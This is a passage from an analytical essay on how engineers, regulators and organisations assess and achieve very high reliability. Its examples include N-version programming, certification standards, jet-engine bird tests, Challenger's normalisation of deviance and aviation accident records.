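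Engineers usually get around this problem by testing parts separately and multiplying their failure rates. Suppose a reactor has two shutdown channels, either of which can stop it, and each fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, demands. Engineers could establish each channel's rate at 95% confidence with 30,000 demands without a failure, then claim a combined rate that would take 300 million demands to test directly.

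If 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that makes both fail, the two channels fail together about once in 200,000 demands, which is 500 times as often as multiplying their separate failure rates would suggest. Adding more channels exposed to the same cause would not improve this figure. The 5% is only an illustration, but even if just one failure in 1,000 is shared, the channels fail together about 11 times as often as the multiplication suggests.

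This is common-cause failure, in which several backup parts fail at once for the same reason. Engineers can prevent much of it in hardware by putting the parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies, but not all of it. An aircraft crashed in the 1980s because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system. Separate boxes also don't protect against a design mistake, because every copy contains it.

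One response is to have separate teams write programs to the same specification, then use the output that most of the programs agree on. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two US universities each write a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases, which they considered equivalent to about 20 years of use.

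Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 if the failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The programs that failed together often came from different universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the students. One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second possibility.

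Shared training is one explanation, but even programs written by people with nothing in common would tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, and that each program independently has a one in 100 chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 10,000. Two programs will both fail on one input in a million, which is 100 times as often as multiplying their overall rates would suggest.

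Knight and Leveson tested only one small program, and they claimed that voting may help less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. A repeat of their experiment supports both points. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding systems from several companies. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the entry test. They failed together in 429 cases out of a million, against 115 expected, and most of the errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. But when three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the possible trios did not fail at all. By the formula above, a million tests without a failure support a claim of at most about one failure in 330,000, so they fall far short of showing that even these trios would fail only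 once in a billion cases.

A longer experiment could not easily show whether the programs in a very reliable system fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A tester could run them for 100 years, probably see no shared failure, conclude that they were independent, and claim a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the real one. To avoid this error, the tester has to measure how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system directly.

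A third-party reviewer is also a kind of backup. If a maker's engineers and a reviewer each miss one dangerous flaw in 100, then one in 10,000 would get past both only if their misses were independent. The flaws that the maker missed are mostly the difficult ones, so the reviewer will probably miss more than one in 100 of them, even if the two learned from different textbooks. Review still helps, for the same reason that voting does, but we can't calculate how much by multiplying the two miss rates.

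### When the safety analysis itself is wrong

Even a perfect calculation of a failure rate depends on an argument, and arguments contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out what this does to very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about 1,000 times the reported figure.

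The chance that a safety analysis contains a serious flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though errors can be fatal. Safety analysts have more time to check their work, but they are unlikely to be thousands of times more careful.

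For most estimates, a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than reported as higher. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. A stronger objection to the formula is that its result depends on a number nobody knows, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. If that chance is one in a million rather than one in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw only doubles the reported risk. The formula therefore shows that a report cannot justify a figure like one in a billion by its own calculation, however careful, but it does not show that the true risk is high.

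Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, of City, University of London, apply the same reasoning to certification in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024). Suppose a regulator is 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a billion demands, and certain that it fails no more than once in 1,000. The regulator can then promise the public only that the chance of failure on any one demand is at most about one in 100,000. Strengthening the one-in-a-billion claim to one in a trillion would barely change this figure, because nearly all the risk comes from the 1% of doubt. Strigini gave an aviation example in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), a talk to other specialists. If 90% of newly certified airliner models crash at most once in ten million flights, but 10% crash once in 100, a passenger on a new model accepts a risk of up to about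 one in 1,000 per flight.

These percentages are invented, and the actual record of new airliners is much better than the second example suggests. Bishop and colleagues want regulators to replace the invented percentages with real ones by studying how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly.

### False precision and the retreat into compliance

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could know that complex software was very highly reliable until it had been in use for a very long time, so a regulator that sets such a target cannot confirm beforehand that it has been met. They did not say that such reliability was impossible to achieve. The Bell telephone company's switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990.

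The aviation industry's software standard, DO-178B, sets no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no method of estimating them was trustworthy enough. Instead, it lists good practices for developers to follow and document. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that no such method existed but thought that good practice fell far short of the assurance needed. If a method has succeeded on all of n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next product will fall short is still one in 12. In the terms used by Bishop and colleagues, that is a doubt of about 8%, which outweighs everything else.

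They preferred to design the wider system so that it does not need such reliable software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed other protection.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that requirements had become stricter, with little progress in demonstrating that systems met them. The protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, 100 times stricter than the corresponding figure for Sizewell B. They also disliked two ways people had used their earlier paper. Some engineers used it to argue for abandoning probabilities for design faults altogether, on the grounds that demanding them wastes money and tempts people to fool themselves. Others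 argued that, since nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, the aviation standard was right not to require such a demonstration.

Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both. Giving a precise failure rate without saying how confident people should be in it is misleading, but the remedy is to state the confidence as well. A probabilistic argument will show when the evidence supports only a weak claim, and whether to accept the risk then becomes a political decision. They warned against falling back on compliance-based schemes because these give people little incentive to learn which practices work. IEC 61508, for instance, recommends stricter practices for more critical software, but its users still had not agreed on how reliable a system is likely to be if its makers follow them. This is the difference between a compliance review and an adequacy review, and they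 thought engineers had not collected the data to connect the two.

Daniels and Tudor defend the aviation standard. By 2022, engineers had used it and its successor for nearly 30 years, and about 27,000 commercial jets were in service. In that time, no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to meet its requirements. They also think the statistical models wrongly assume that a program's chance of failing stays the same from one run to the next. A program that mishandles leap days and starts running on 1 March 2016 will run flawlessly for four years and then fail on 29 February 2020.

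The leap-day example is convincing, but it weakens the case for testing. If the chance of failure can rise suddenly, three billion hours without a failure is a minimum and may not be enough. The safety record is better evidence, because it shows that good practice can produce very reliable software even if nobody could have proved it reliable beforehand. But the record comes from one industry with a huge amount of flying to learn from, and it leaves out accidents in which the requirements were wrong. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that requirements are the weak point. For example, the software that pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 did what its requirements specified.

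### Faster tests, track records and proofs

Computers have become much faster since 1993, which removes part of the original difficulty. A thousand machines, each simulating flight at a thousand times real speed, would get through three billion hours in about four months. Butler and Finelli had already noted that fast testing could work for a system that receives inputs rarely. If a system handles one input a day and testers can run ten a second, the expected testing time in their example falls from over a million years to about 16 months. They thought this would seldom help with flight controls, which handle inputs constantly and so leave little idle time to skip.

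But a simulated hour is useful only if the simulation is accurate, which is the problem of relevance again. Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation has raised the limits of testing, but say the main doubts now concern the test equipment and the program that judges whether each answer is correct. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the simulator leaves out something important, running it for another billion hours does not reduce that chance.

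Another approach is to let a system into service cautiously and learn from its record. Bishop and colleagues use a method they call conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states how confident they are in the safety claim, then assumes the worst pattern of failure consistent with that confidence and the record so far. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 missions. After 1,000 missions without an accident, the assessor can put the risk of an accident on the next mission at no more than about one in 10,000. Ordinary testing would need 30,000 clean missions to support the same figure at 95% confidence, although this is a somewhat different kind of claim.

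In *Indefeasible Assurance*, the computer scientist John Rushby uses this method to explain how certifying aircraft software can make sense. By his account, a new model starts with only a few aircraft, so the regulator needs confidence in only the first six months of flying. Those months provide the evidence for the next six, when more aircraft are flying. The regulator can ground the fleet if something goes wrong.

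This is sensible for airliners, but it works much less well for extreme risks. The method depends on gaining experience while the possible losses are still small, but a large dam is full or nearly full for most of its life, and the people below it are exposed from the start. The bound on the risk is also highest in early operation, when there is no record. Strigini suggests reducing this early risk with backup claims, which are weaker safety arguments that would still hold if the main one failed. If there were good evidence that even the bad 10% of models in the airliner example would crash no more than once in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would fall from about one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. Regulators often ask for evidence that looks superfluous if the main argument is correct, and Strigini thinks this explains why they are right to do so.

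Assessors can also look for evidence that a program contains no dangerous faults at all. Such a program will never fail, so the assessor needs to estimate only the probability that it is free of these faults. Littlewood shows how even a modest estimate can be useful. Sizewell B had a complicated primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup. If the primary failed once in 10,000 demands and there were a one in 100 chance that the backup had any fault, the two would fail together at most once in a million demands, even if a faulty backup failed every time the primary did.

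This method still multiplies probabilities, but it avoids the mistake that Knight and Leveson exposed. It assumes only that the primary is no more likely to fail if the backup is faulty, not that two faulty systems will fail at different times. The one in 100 is hard to justify, and doing so probably requires a very simple backup. A reactor can have such a backup because shutting down is usually safe, whereas an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop.

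The best evidence that a program has no faults is a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. A proof covers every possible input, including those that would take 340,000 years to turn up in a test. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no real problem for which proofs gave practically complete assurance. By 2022 Daniels and Tudor were describing automated program proof as practical and affordable, and Microsoft was using a related tool to check the drivers that connect Windows to other devices. In a trial with car software, three methods of checking each found all 48 errors the organisers had planted. A tool based on formal proof also found a 49th error, which nobody had planted, and took 60 to 80% less time. Tudor works for the company that makes the tool, so an independent repeat of the trial would be useful.

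Proofs can contain mistakes, but checking them by computer makes this a small worry compared with errors in the specification, which were also at fault in Leveson's chemical plant and Mars lander cases. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. To stop pilots from using the brakes on the wings and the reverse thrust in the air, its software was required to block them until both main wheels were carrying weight. This delayed them after landing. The software met the requirement, and a proof would have confirmed that it did so for every possible landing, including this one.

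A proof therefore removes one source of doubt almost completely but leaves the others unchanged. For a simple backup whose job is easy to specify, this may be enough to justify a claim like one in 100. For a system that must handle everything that might happen on a runway, most of the remaining risk is in the specification, because the people who write it have to know what to ask for. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had proved turned out to be false in practice. Without such a record, a regulator has to guess how much a proof should reduce the doubt.

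## Field studies: how engineers, operators and regulators use judgement

Someone has to decide what a specification should require and whether a test is realistic enough. Since the 1980s, sociologists, anthropologists and political scientists have studied how people in dangerous industries make these decisions.

### Firing birds at jet engines

Before the FAA approves a new jet engine, engineers run it at high power on an outdoor stand and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. One test uses a single four-pound bird, or an eight-pound bird for very large engines (Downer 2009, *Epistemological Chicken*). The engine may stop afterwards, but it must not catch fire, break apart or throw pieces of blade through its casing. Other tests use volleys of eight 1.5-pound birds or sixteen three-ounce birds. After these, the engine must keep running for at least five minutes without losing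 more than a quarter of its power.

Downer compared the FAA's reasons for these requirements with the objections of its critics, and found disputes about nearly every detail. The FAA specifies the weight of the birds but not the species, so chickens stand in for ducks and gulls. After a cormorant badly damaged an American Airlines engine in 2004, the airline's spokesperson explained that cormorants are meatier and bonier than other birds. Engineers have also found that small differences in a bird's density change how much of it each fan blade has to cut through.

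The number of birds used in the test is also open to question. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, many more than the sixteen small birds in the test. No test uses several large birds at once, although geese fly in flocks and brought down the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in January 2009.

The cannon fires the birds at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an airliner at take-off and landing. Critics wanted 250 knots, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that 200 knots puts the greatest stress on the most vulnerable part of the blade, so a faster bird would make the test easier to pass. The Air Line Pilots Association called this an unproven assumption.

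The FAA settles these arguments when it writes the rule, but running the test takes more judgement. An engine that seems to have failed may pass if two birds hit the same blade, which the FAA considers unrepresentative. It may also fail despite seeming to pass, if the birds missed its weakest point. Engineers have to work out beforehand where that point is, which can change with the bird's weight and speed.

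Downer thinks that both sides of the dispute over bird speed in engine tests rely on assumptions nobody can test. This seems too strong, because the US Air Force has a cannon that fires four-pound birds at over 1,000 miles an hour, and engineers could try both speeds on the same design. But the results might not apply to the next design, and each trial could destroy a very expensive engine. Downer also accepts that aircraft engines routinely ingest birds without trouble, and that no efficient engine could survive a flock of large geese. The standard therefore includes a decision about which bird strikes the public should tolerate, and an inspector who checks that an engine passed does not reconsider that decision.

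### Missile tests and the people who believe them

The accuracy of nuclear missiles has never been tested in war. In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1993) traced US missile guidance through several generations of weapons, drawing heavily on interviews with the people who built it. US test missiles flew west from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, but missiles aimed at the Soviet Union would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics argued that differences in gravity along the two routes could throw the missiles off course. Defenders replied that engineers had measured these differences and corrected for them.

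MacKenzie found that engineers who worked on the tests were privately sceptical about using them to predict wartime performance because, as Downer puts it, they knew the hidden assumptions. He described a "certainty trough", in which doubt is lowest among people who are committed to a programme and use its results without producing them. Doubt is high among the people who produce the results, because they know the weaknesses, and among outsiders who distrust the whole programme. If this pattern is general, a third-party reviewer who reads test reports but never watches a test may be more confident in the results than the engineers who wrote the reports.

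Judgements about how realistic a test is can also change under political pressure. *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) uses official testimony and technical criticism to study a US system for hitting incoming warheads in space. In the tests, the defenders knew when and from which direction the target would arrive. The target also carried a GPS device or a radio beacon, because no suitable radar could follow the early part of its flight.

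Two flights in 1997 and 1998 collected data on various decoys, including some shaped like warheads. The programme then used fewer and simpler decoys, which looked very different from the warhead on the interceptor's infrared sensor. Critics said the interceptor could not tell realistic decoys apart from the warhead. The general in charge acknowledged that the tests did not seriously challenge the interceptor's ability to do so and said they were meant to show that one object could hit another. Even so, only one of the first three interception attempts succeeded.

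The Bush administration deployed the system early, partly on the grounds that this would allow more realistic testing, but Spinardi found that testing became less demanding. Engineers could learn most from difficult tests, but the programme needed successes to show Congress and the public, and failures made managers more cautious.

### Regulators who judge people

A regulator could try to escape such pressures by doing its own examination of each design. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, argues that the FAA cannot do this for a modern airliner, and that more money alone would not change this. The necessary judgements depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working on a design and cannot fully write down.

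The FAA therefore appoints experienced engineers at the manufacturer to oversee tests and check designs on its behalf. In 1980 there were about three of these engineers for each member of the FAA's certification staff. By 1992 there were 11, and in some specialities more than 30. An internal review in 1989 found that the agency had delegated almost all the certification of the Boeing 747-400's flight management computer. Its own staff did not know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or verify that Boeing had met them. The FAA identified 23 subjects in which it needed its own specialist and tried to hire them, but it had filled only eight of the posts.

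Downer argues that the FAA still contributes through "second-order" regulation, in which its staff judge the people who make the calculations because they can't judge every calculation themselves. They talk constantly with engineers, hear which teams other engineers respect, and notice when well-regarded people have doubts about a design. Regulators elsewhere told interviewers much the same in the 1990s. One at the British Ministry of Defence said that a single company could contain excellent teams and others "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" (a slot machine). A regulator in the oil industry asked contractors not to replace key people without consulting him.

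This makes sense as long as good engineers have a reason to speak frankly. Manufacturers have a strong interest in avoiding crashes. After several accidents to the DC-10 in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy it, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. But manufacturers also risk enormous sums of money on getting new models approved, and Boeing's delegated certification of the 737 MAX later became the best-known example of this conflict.

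A regulator who does not understand a system may also be unable to tell a good engineer from a persuasive one. The National Academies' *Type Certification and Rule Making* says FAA staff should know enough to challenge the industry, ask the right questions and go beyond the letter of a standard. But in 2004, US government auditors examined the training records of 90 FAA certification engineers and found that 43% had received little or no technical training that directly supported their work. Many had taken courses in management and human relations instead. Downer takes this as a sign that the agency's real job is to judge people, but it could equally mean that the agency was losing the knowledge it needed to judge them well.

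His evidence comes mainly from government reports and correspondence with engineers. It shows convincingly that the FAA relied on the people it regulated, but it reveals much less about how often FAA staff trusted the wrong ones.

### When operators depart from procedures

In "Unruly technology" (1988), the British sociologist Brian Wynne argued that people who run complex systems develop their own practical rules, which official descriptions leave out. He thought all good field research on normally operating technologies found experts making uncertain judgements behind a public image of rule-following. Wynne wanted experts to admit this and discuss it with the public.

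A 1984 explosion at Abbeystead, in the north of England, shows how such a practical rule can go wrong. Operators of a water tunnel there had been leaving a valve slightly open, contrary to the design, to stop silt from discolouring the water. This was a sensible answer to the problem they knew about, but it let the tunnel partly empty when the pumps were off, and methane from the surrounding rock collected in the space. When staff started the pumps to show the system to a group of villagers, the water pushed the gas into the valve house, where it exploded and killed 16 people.

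In *Shouldering Risks*, the anthropologist Constance Perin studied four events at three US nuclear plants, including a leaking valve inside a reactor's containment building. She interviewed some sixty experts about them and drew on earlier fieldwork at eleven plants in the United States and abroad. The plants investigated their own problems and ordered changes, but too often a later problem revealed that the changes had not worked or that nobody had made them. Perin blamed this partly on the industry's habit of valuing calculation above experience. Refuelling, testing safety equipment and upgrading the plant all create conditions that the original safety calculations did not cover, and the people doing this work learn things the calculations leave out.

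Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research on workplace safety rules from 1986 onwards and found two opposing views. On one view, experts design rules in advance as fixed limits, and managers should suppress violations. On the other, skilled workers continually adapt rules to circumstances that no rule-writer could list, and this ability is a large part of their competence. Drawing on both views, Hale and Borys recommended that organisations monitor how their rules work in practice and keep revising them.

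How much adaptation a rule needs depends on how specific it is. "Wear an approved hard hat on the site" is easier to follow and check than "control the risks". But as Hale, Borys and Adams explain in *Safety regulation*, the more exactly a rule specifies an action, the more exceptions it has, and following it may sometimes be dangerous. After an accident that no rule covered, regulators tend to add another detailed rule, so the rule book grows. Specific rules are most useful in emergencies that the rule-writers foresaw, because people then have little time to decide.

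In *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason describes most rule violations as deliberate but not malicious, and says the operators at Chernobyl in 1986 were in a double bind. They were trying to complete a test of whether the plant could power its emergency cooling pumps until the backup generators started. Following rules can also be dangerous. According to *Bending the rules* (2016), studies in the US nuclear industry found that most problems with procedures came from people continuing to follow incorrect ones.

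Departing from a correct rule can be disastrous. At a nuclear fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, in 1999, workers poured uranium into a tank from a bucket, although the official rule required them to use pipes. The resulting radiation accident caused 49 casualties, according to *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*. Smaller departures may also be a warning sign. *When good workers ignore the rules* reports research in which people intentionally broke a rule in nearly half of day-to-day operations, even in the most reliable organisations. Those who did so were two to three times as likely to make unintentional errors. Breaking rules may not have caused the errors, since difficult conditions or poor training could produce both.

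Workers can rely on experience to judge when to bend a rule only if they notice the consequences of their mistakes. *Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007), an ethnographic study of road maintenance crews, found that people underestimated known harms when the effects were delayed. Extreme risks are harder to judge this way, because an operator may take the same shortcut for a whole career without seeing the accident the rule is meant to prevent.

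### Strict procedure and local discretion on aircraft carriers

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations and studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and a large electricity company. Researchers went to sea with the carriers and watched crews launch and land aircraft on a crowded deck, often at night.

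Researchers studying Navy aircraft carriers found detailed procedures, constant training and a strict chain of command. But when flying became intense, senior officers deferred to more junior specialists who had the relevant skill. Anyone on deck, including the lowest-ranking sailor, had the authority and the duty to stop flight operations if they saw a danger. The Navy did not punish people who did this in good faith and turned out to be wrong. In one well-known story, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. The commander sent airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched for the tool, and praised the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

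Air traffic controllers also used discretion when they had time to talk. When one controller's screen became crowded, colleagues gathered round to watch for conflicts between aircraft, often without being asked. For certain emergencies that left no time to talk, the control centres had rehearsed responses that assigned each person a task.

These findings weaken the idea that an organisation must choose between obedience and judgement. But the researchers deliberately picked organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar organisations that had bad ones, so they could not tell which habits made them safe. Leveson's explanation for air traffic control, that its designers left enough space between aircraft for people to correct mistakes, would fit the same observations. Carriers and control centres also practise their main task many times a day, and small errors show up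 quickly. Operators of a technology whose worst failure has never happened get much less practice at preventing it.

### Close calls with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan chose US nuclear weapons as a hard test for Perrow's theory of normal accidents, because their safety record looked so good. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched military archives and interviewed people who had handled the weapons, and found many close calls that earlier accounts had missed.

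Several false alarms happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night a guard at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm incorrectly, and it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that a war had begun. After the base learned there was no attack, an officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing and stopped them.

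A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. Other radars that could have corrected the mistake were not working.

Sagan concluded that added safety devices can create new ways to fail, as the sabotage alarm did. He also doubted that military discipline always helps people learn. Officers had reasons to hide mistakes from their superiors, and official accounts sometimes described a close call as proof that the system worked. A strong shared culture, which the Berkeley group admired, can make this worse by encouraging loyalty and secrecy.

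None of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion, and the officer at Volk Field showed the kind of local initiative that the Berkeley group observed on carriers. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed organisations could prevent every accident, and had only tried to explain how some perform so well. That describes their research fairly, but a regulator would need the stronger claim to rely on good organisation against an extreme risk.

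### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Excellent engineers and thorough discussion may not be enough to supply the judgement that rules need. NASA largely had both before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had largely followed the safety rules. She had expected to find that they had broken the rules to keep to the schedule, but she changed her mind after years of studying NASA's records and transcripts of official interviews, and conducting interviews of her own.

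The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The design assumed that the gas would not damage the rings. Vaughan traced how engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, responded when the gas damaged them.

1. In 1977, tests showed that a joint opened slightly at ignition, when the design required it to close. Engineers disagreed about how serious this was, and concluded after more tests that the rings would still seal.
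2. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned about a twentieth of an inch into a ring. Engineers damaged a ring to almost twice that depth in a laboratory, found that it still sealed, and accepted the risk.
3. Damage became common in 1984. Engineers calculated how deep it could get, and treated damage within that limit as expected.
4. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had blown past a main ring. That spring a main ring failed completely in another joint, and gas damaged the backup. NASA formally restricted further launches because of the problem, but a manager waived the restriction before each one.
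5. On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the joint in the January 1985 launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. A group finds something the design did not predict, studies it and decides it is acceptable. People then compare new damage with the damage already accepted rather than with the original design. Each step looks reasonable to those who take it, and nobody has to hide anything. The engineers presented the damage at formal reviews before flights and documented why they accepted it, so a compliance reviewer would have found most of the paperwork in order.

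The presidential commission that investigated the accident judged the managers more harshly than Vaughan did. It found that Thiokol had reversed its advice to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan did not deny the pressure, but she thought it had become such a normal part of the work that managers could give in to it without believing they were taking an unacceptable risk.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, some of Thiokol's engineers were convinced, correctly, that cold made the O-rings less safe. But they could not prove it with the data they had brought, which included gas leaking past a ring on a warm day as well as on the coldest one. Engineers at NASA were expected to support their concerns with numbers, so the managers treated this one as a weak argument. Years of expert judgement had made the ring damage seem normal, but that evening a strict standard of evidence led managers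 to overrule the experts who wanted to stop the launch.

People can also drift away from written procedures. Scott Snook studied how US fighters came to shoot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. *Practical drift and writing safety rules* (Leemann, 2011) recounts that Snook used the term "practical drift" for the slow separation of local practice from written procedures. An audit that compared practice with procedures might catch this kind of drift, but it would have missed much of what happened at NASA, where the official limits moved along with practice.

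### What a fixed rule protects

A rule against flying again after any O-ring damage would have grounded the shuttle in 1981. Its great advantage is that people would have written it before they had a launch date to meet. It would also have made those who wanted to launch Challenger justify an exception. Instead, Thiokol's engineers had to show, the night before the launch, that flying was unsafe. Fixed limits especially help people of low status, because a worker who can point to a broken rule can stop work without first winning a technical argument with a manager.

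But NASA did have a formal restriction on launches by 1985, and the manager who imposed it could also waive it. A fixed rule withstands schedule pressure only if the person who can grant exceptions is not responsible for the schedule. The pressure-vessel inspector has that power at a hold point.

Complicated machines produce too many anomalies for rule-writers to make every one a reason to stop. They have to choose a few limits in advance, which takes the same kind of judgement as the bird tests. Fixed limits are probably most valuable for warning signs that are easy to measure and tempting to explain away, such as a burned seal that should never have been hot. They are less useful against a danger nobody has thought of, like the methane at Abbeystead.

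These field studies are much better at showing how judgement works than how often it fails. Vaughan started from a disaster and the Berkeley group from organisations with good safety records, so neither can say how many other organisations had the same habits but a different result. The researchers usually needed permission to enter a plant or a ship, and badly run organisations may be less willing to give it. Other researchers can reread NASA's records, but they cannot repeat Perin's interviews under the same conditions or watch the same carrier crew again.

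The closest thing to a repeat of this case came in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up after insulating foam damaged its wing. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and NASA had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The official investigators consulted Vaughan and found the same pattern she had described. This makes her account more convincing, although both accidents happened at one agency and the investigators, like Vaughan, knew the outcome before they began.

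## Comparing industries: why certified airliners are safe and whether others can copy them

Accident records can show how often judgement fails, at least for a technology that people use millions of times a year. Airliners provide the strongest evidence for formal certification. Regulators approve each new design before it carries passengers and hold its critical systems to the one-in-a-billion target, and the aircraft have proved very safe.

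In 2025 airlines made 38.7 million flights and had 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, according to the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026). There was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million between 2012 and 2016. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports a fatal accident rate 60% lower in the past decade than in the one before. Its count leaves out the deadliest crash of 2025, Air India Flight 171, because officials had not yet settled on a cause.

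These figures do not directly confirm the one-in-a-billion target. Confirming it would take about three billion hours under the formula for failure-free testing, and all the jets in Boeing's count have flown just under two billion since 1959. A claim about the whole aircraft is easier to check. If an aircraft has 100 critical systems that each just meet the target, one of them will fail catastrophically about once in ten million hours, and the world's jets now fly 78 million hours a year.

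An earlier edition, Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004), gives the main causes of hull losses, which are accidents that leave an aircraft too damaged to repair economically. Of the 136 losses with known causes in the ten years to 2003, investigators attributed 19 to the aircraft and 84 to the flight crew. That is roughly one loss due to the aircraft for every 10 to 20 million flying hours, so the equipment performed about as well as the certificates implied. However, the figure of 100 systems is only an assumption, and investigators may blame the crew for an accident to which a confusing design contributed.

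Downer calls the safety of certified airliners the aviation paradox. If no test matches real use perfectly, regulators should not be able to predict such low failure rates, and engineers should not be able to achieve them.

### Why the predictions come true

Downer argues that the tests and calculations contribute much less to airliner safety than the official account suggests. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic kind of airliner for almost seventy years. Fly-by-wire controls, which replace mechanical links with electronic signals, and composite materials could save weight and therefore fuel, but manufacturers adopted them only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Downer calls this reluctance to change "design stability."

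A new airliner closely resembles older ones, so experience with the older ones still applies to it. Jets have made almost a billion flights, enough for rare combinations of weather, wear and error to occur. Investigators study the resulting failures, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years, and engineers change the design. The lessons are often very specific, such as those about the glued and riveted joints on the Aloha aircraft, and would be of little use if the next aircraft were built in a completely different way.

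A regulator can therefore look at how earlier aircraft performed, check that the design changes will not make the new one less safe, and expect a similar failure rate. Downer compares this to judging an army rifle by how often such rifles have failed before. A stable design and a good record are enough to predict the failure rate, but reducing it also requires learning from accidents.

The 737 family fits this account well. By Boeing's figures, the original models of the 1960s had 1.76 hull losses per million flights, and the versions that entered service from the late 1990s have had 0.16. But these figures also fit the simpler explanation that new technology makes aircraft safer. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits the technologies introduced with each generation of jets, along with continuous smaller improvements. Airbus sells those technologies, but Breakthrough Institute's *Wide-Body Aircraft*,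 a case study from a US think tank, takes a similar view. It reports that the Boeing 707 of the 1950s, which had a novel layout with its engines under the wings, proved significantly safer than the Comet.

The two explanations are compatible if manufacturers introduce new technology slowly enough to learn about it first, but it is hard to say how slow that is. Downer acknowledges in a note that many aviation engineers regarded the switch to composites as a radical innovation, but he classes it as cautious because of the military experience with composites. Without an independent measure of how much a design has changed, analysts may call it stable because it turned out to be safe.

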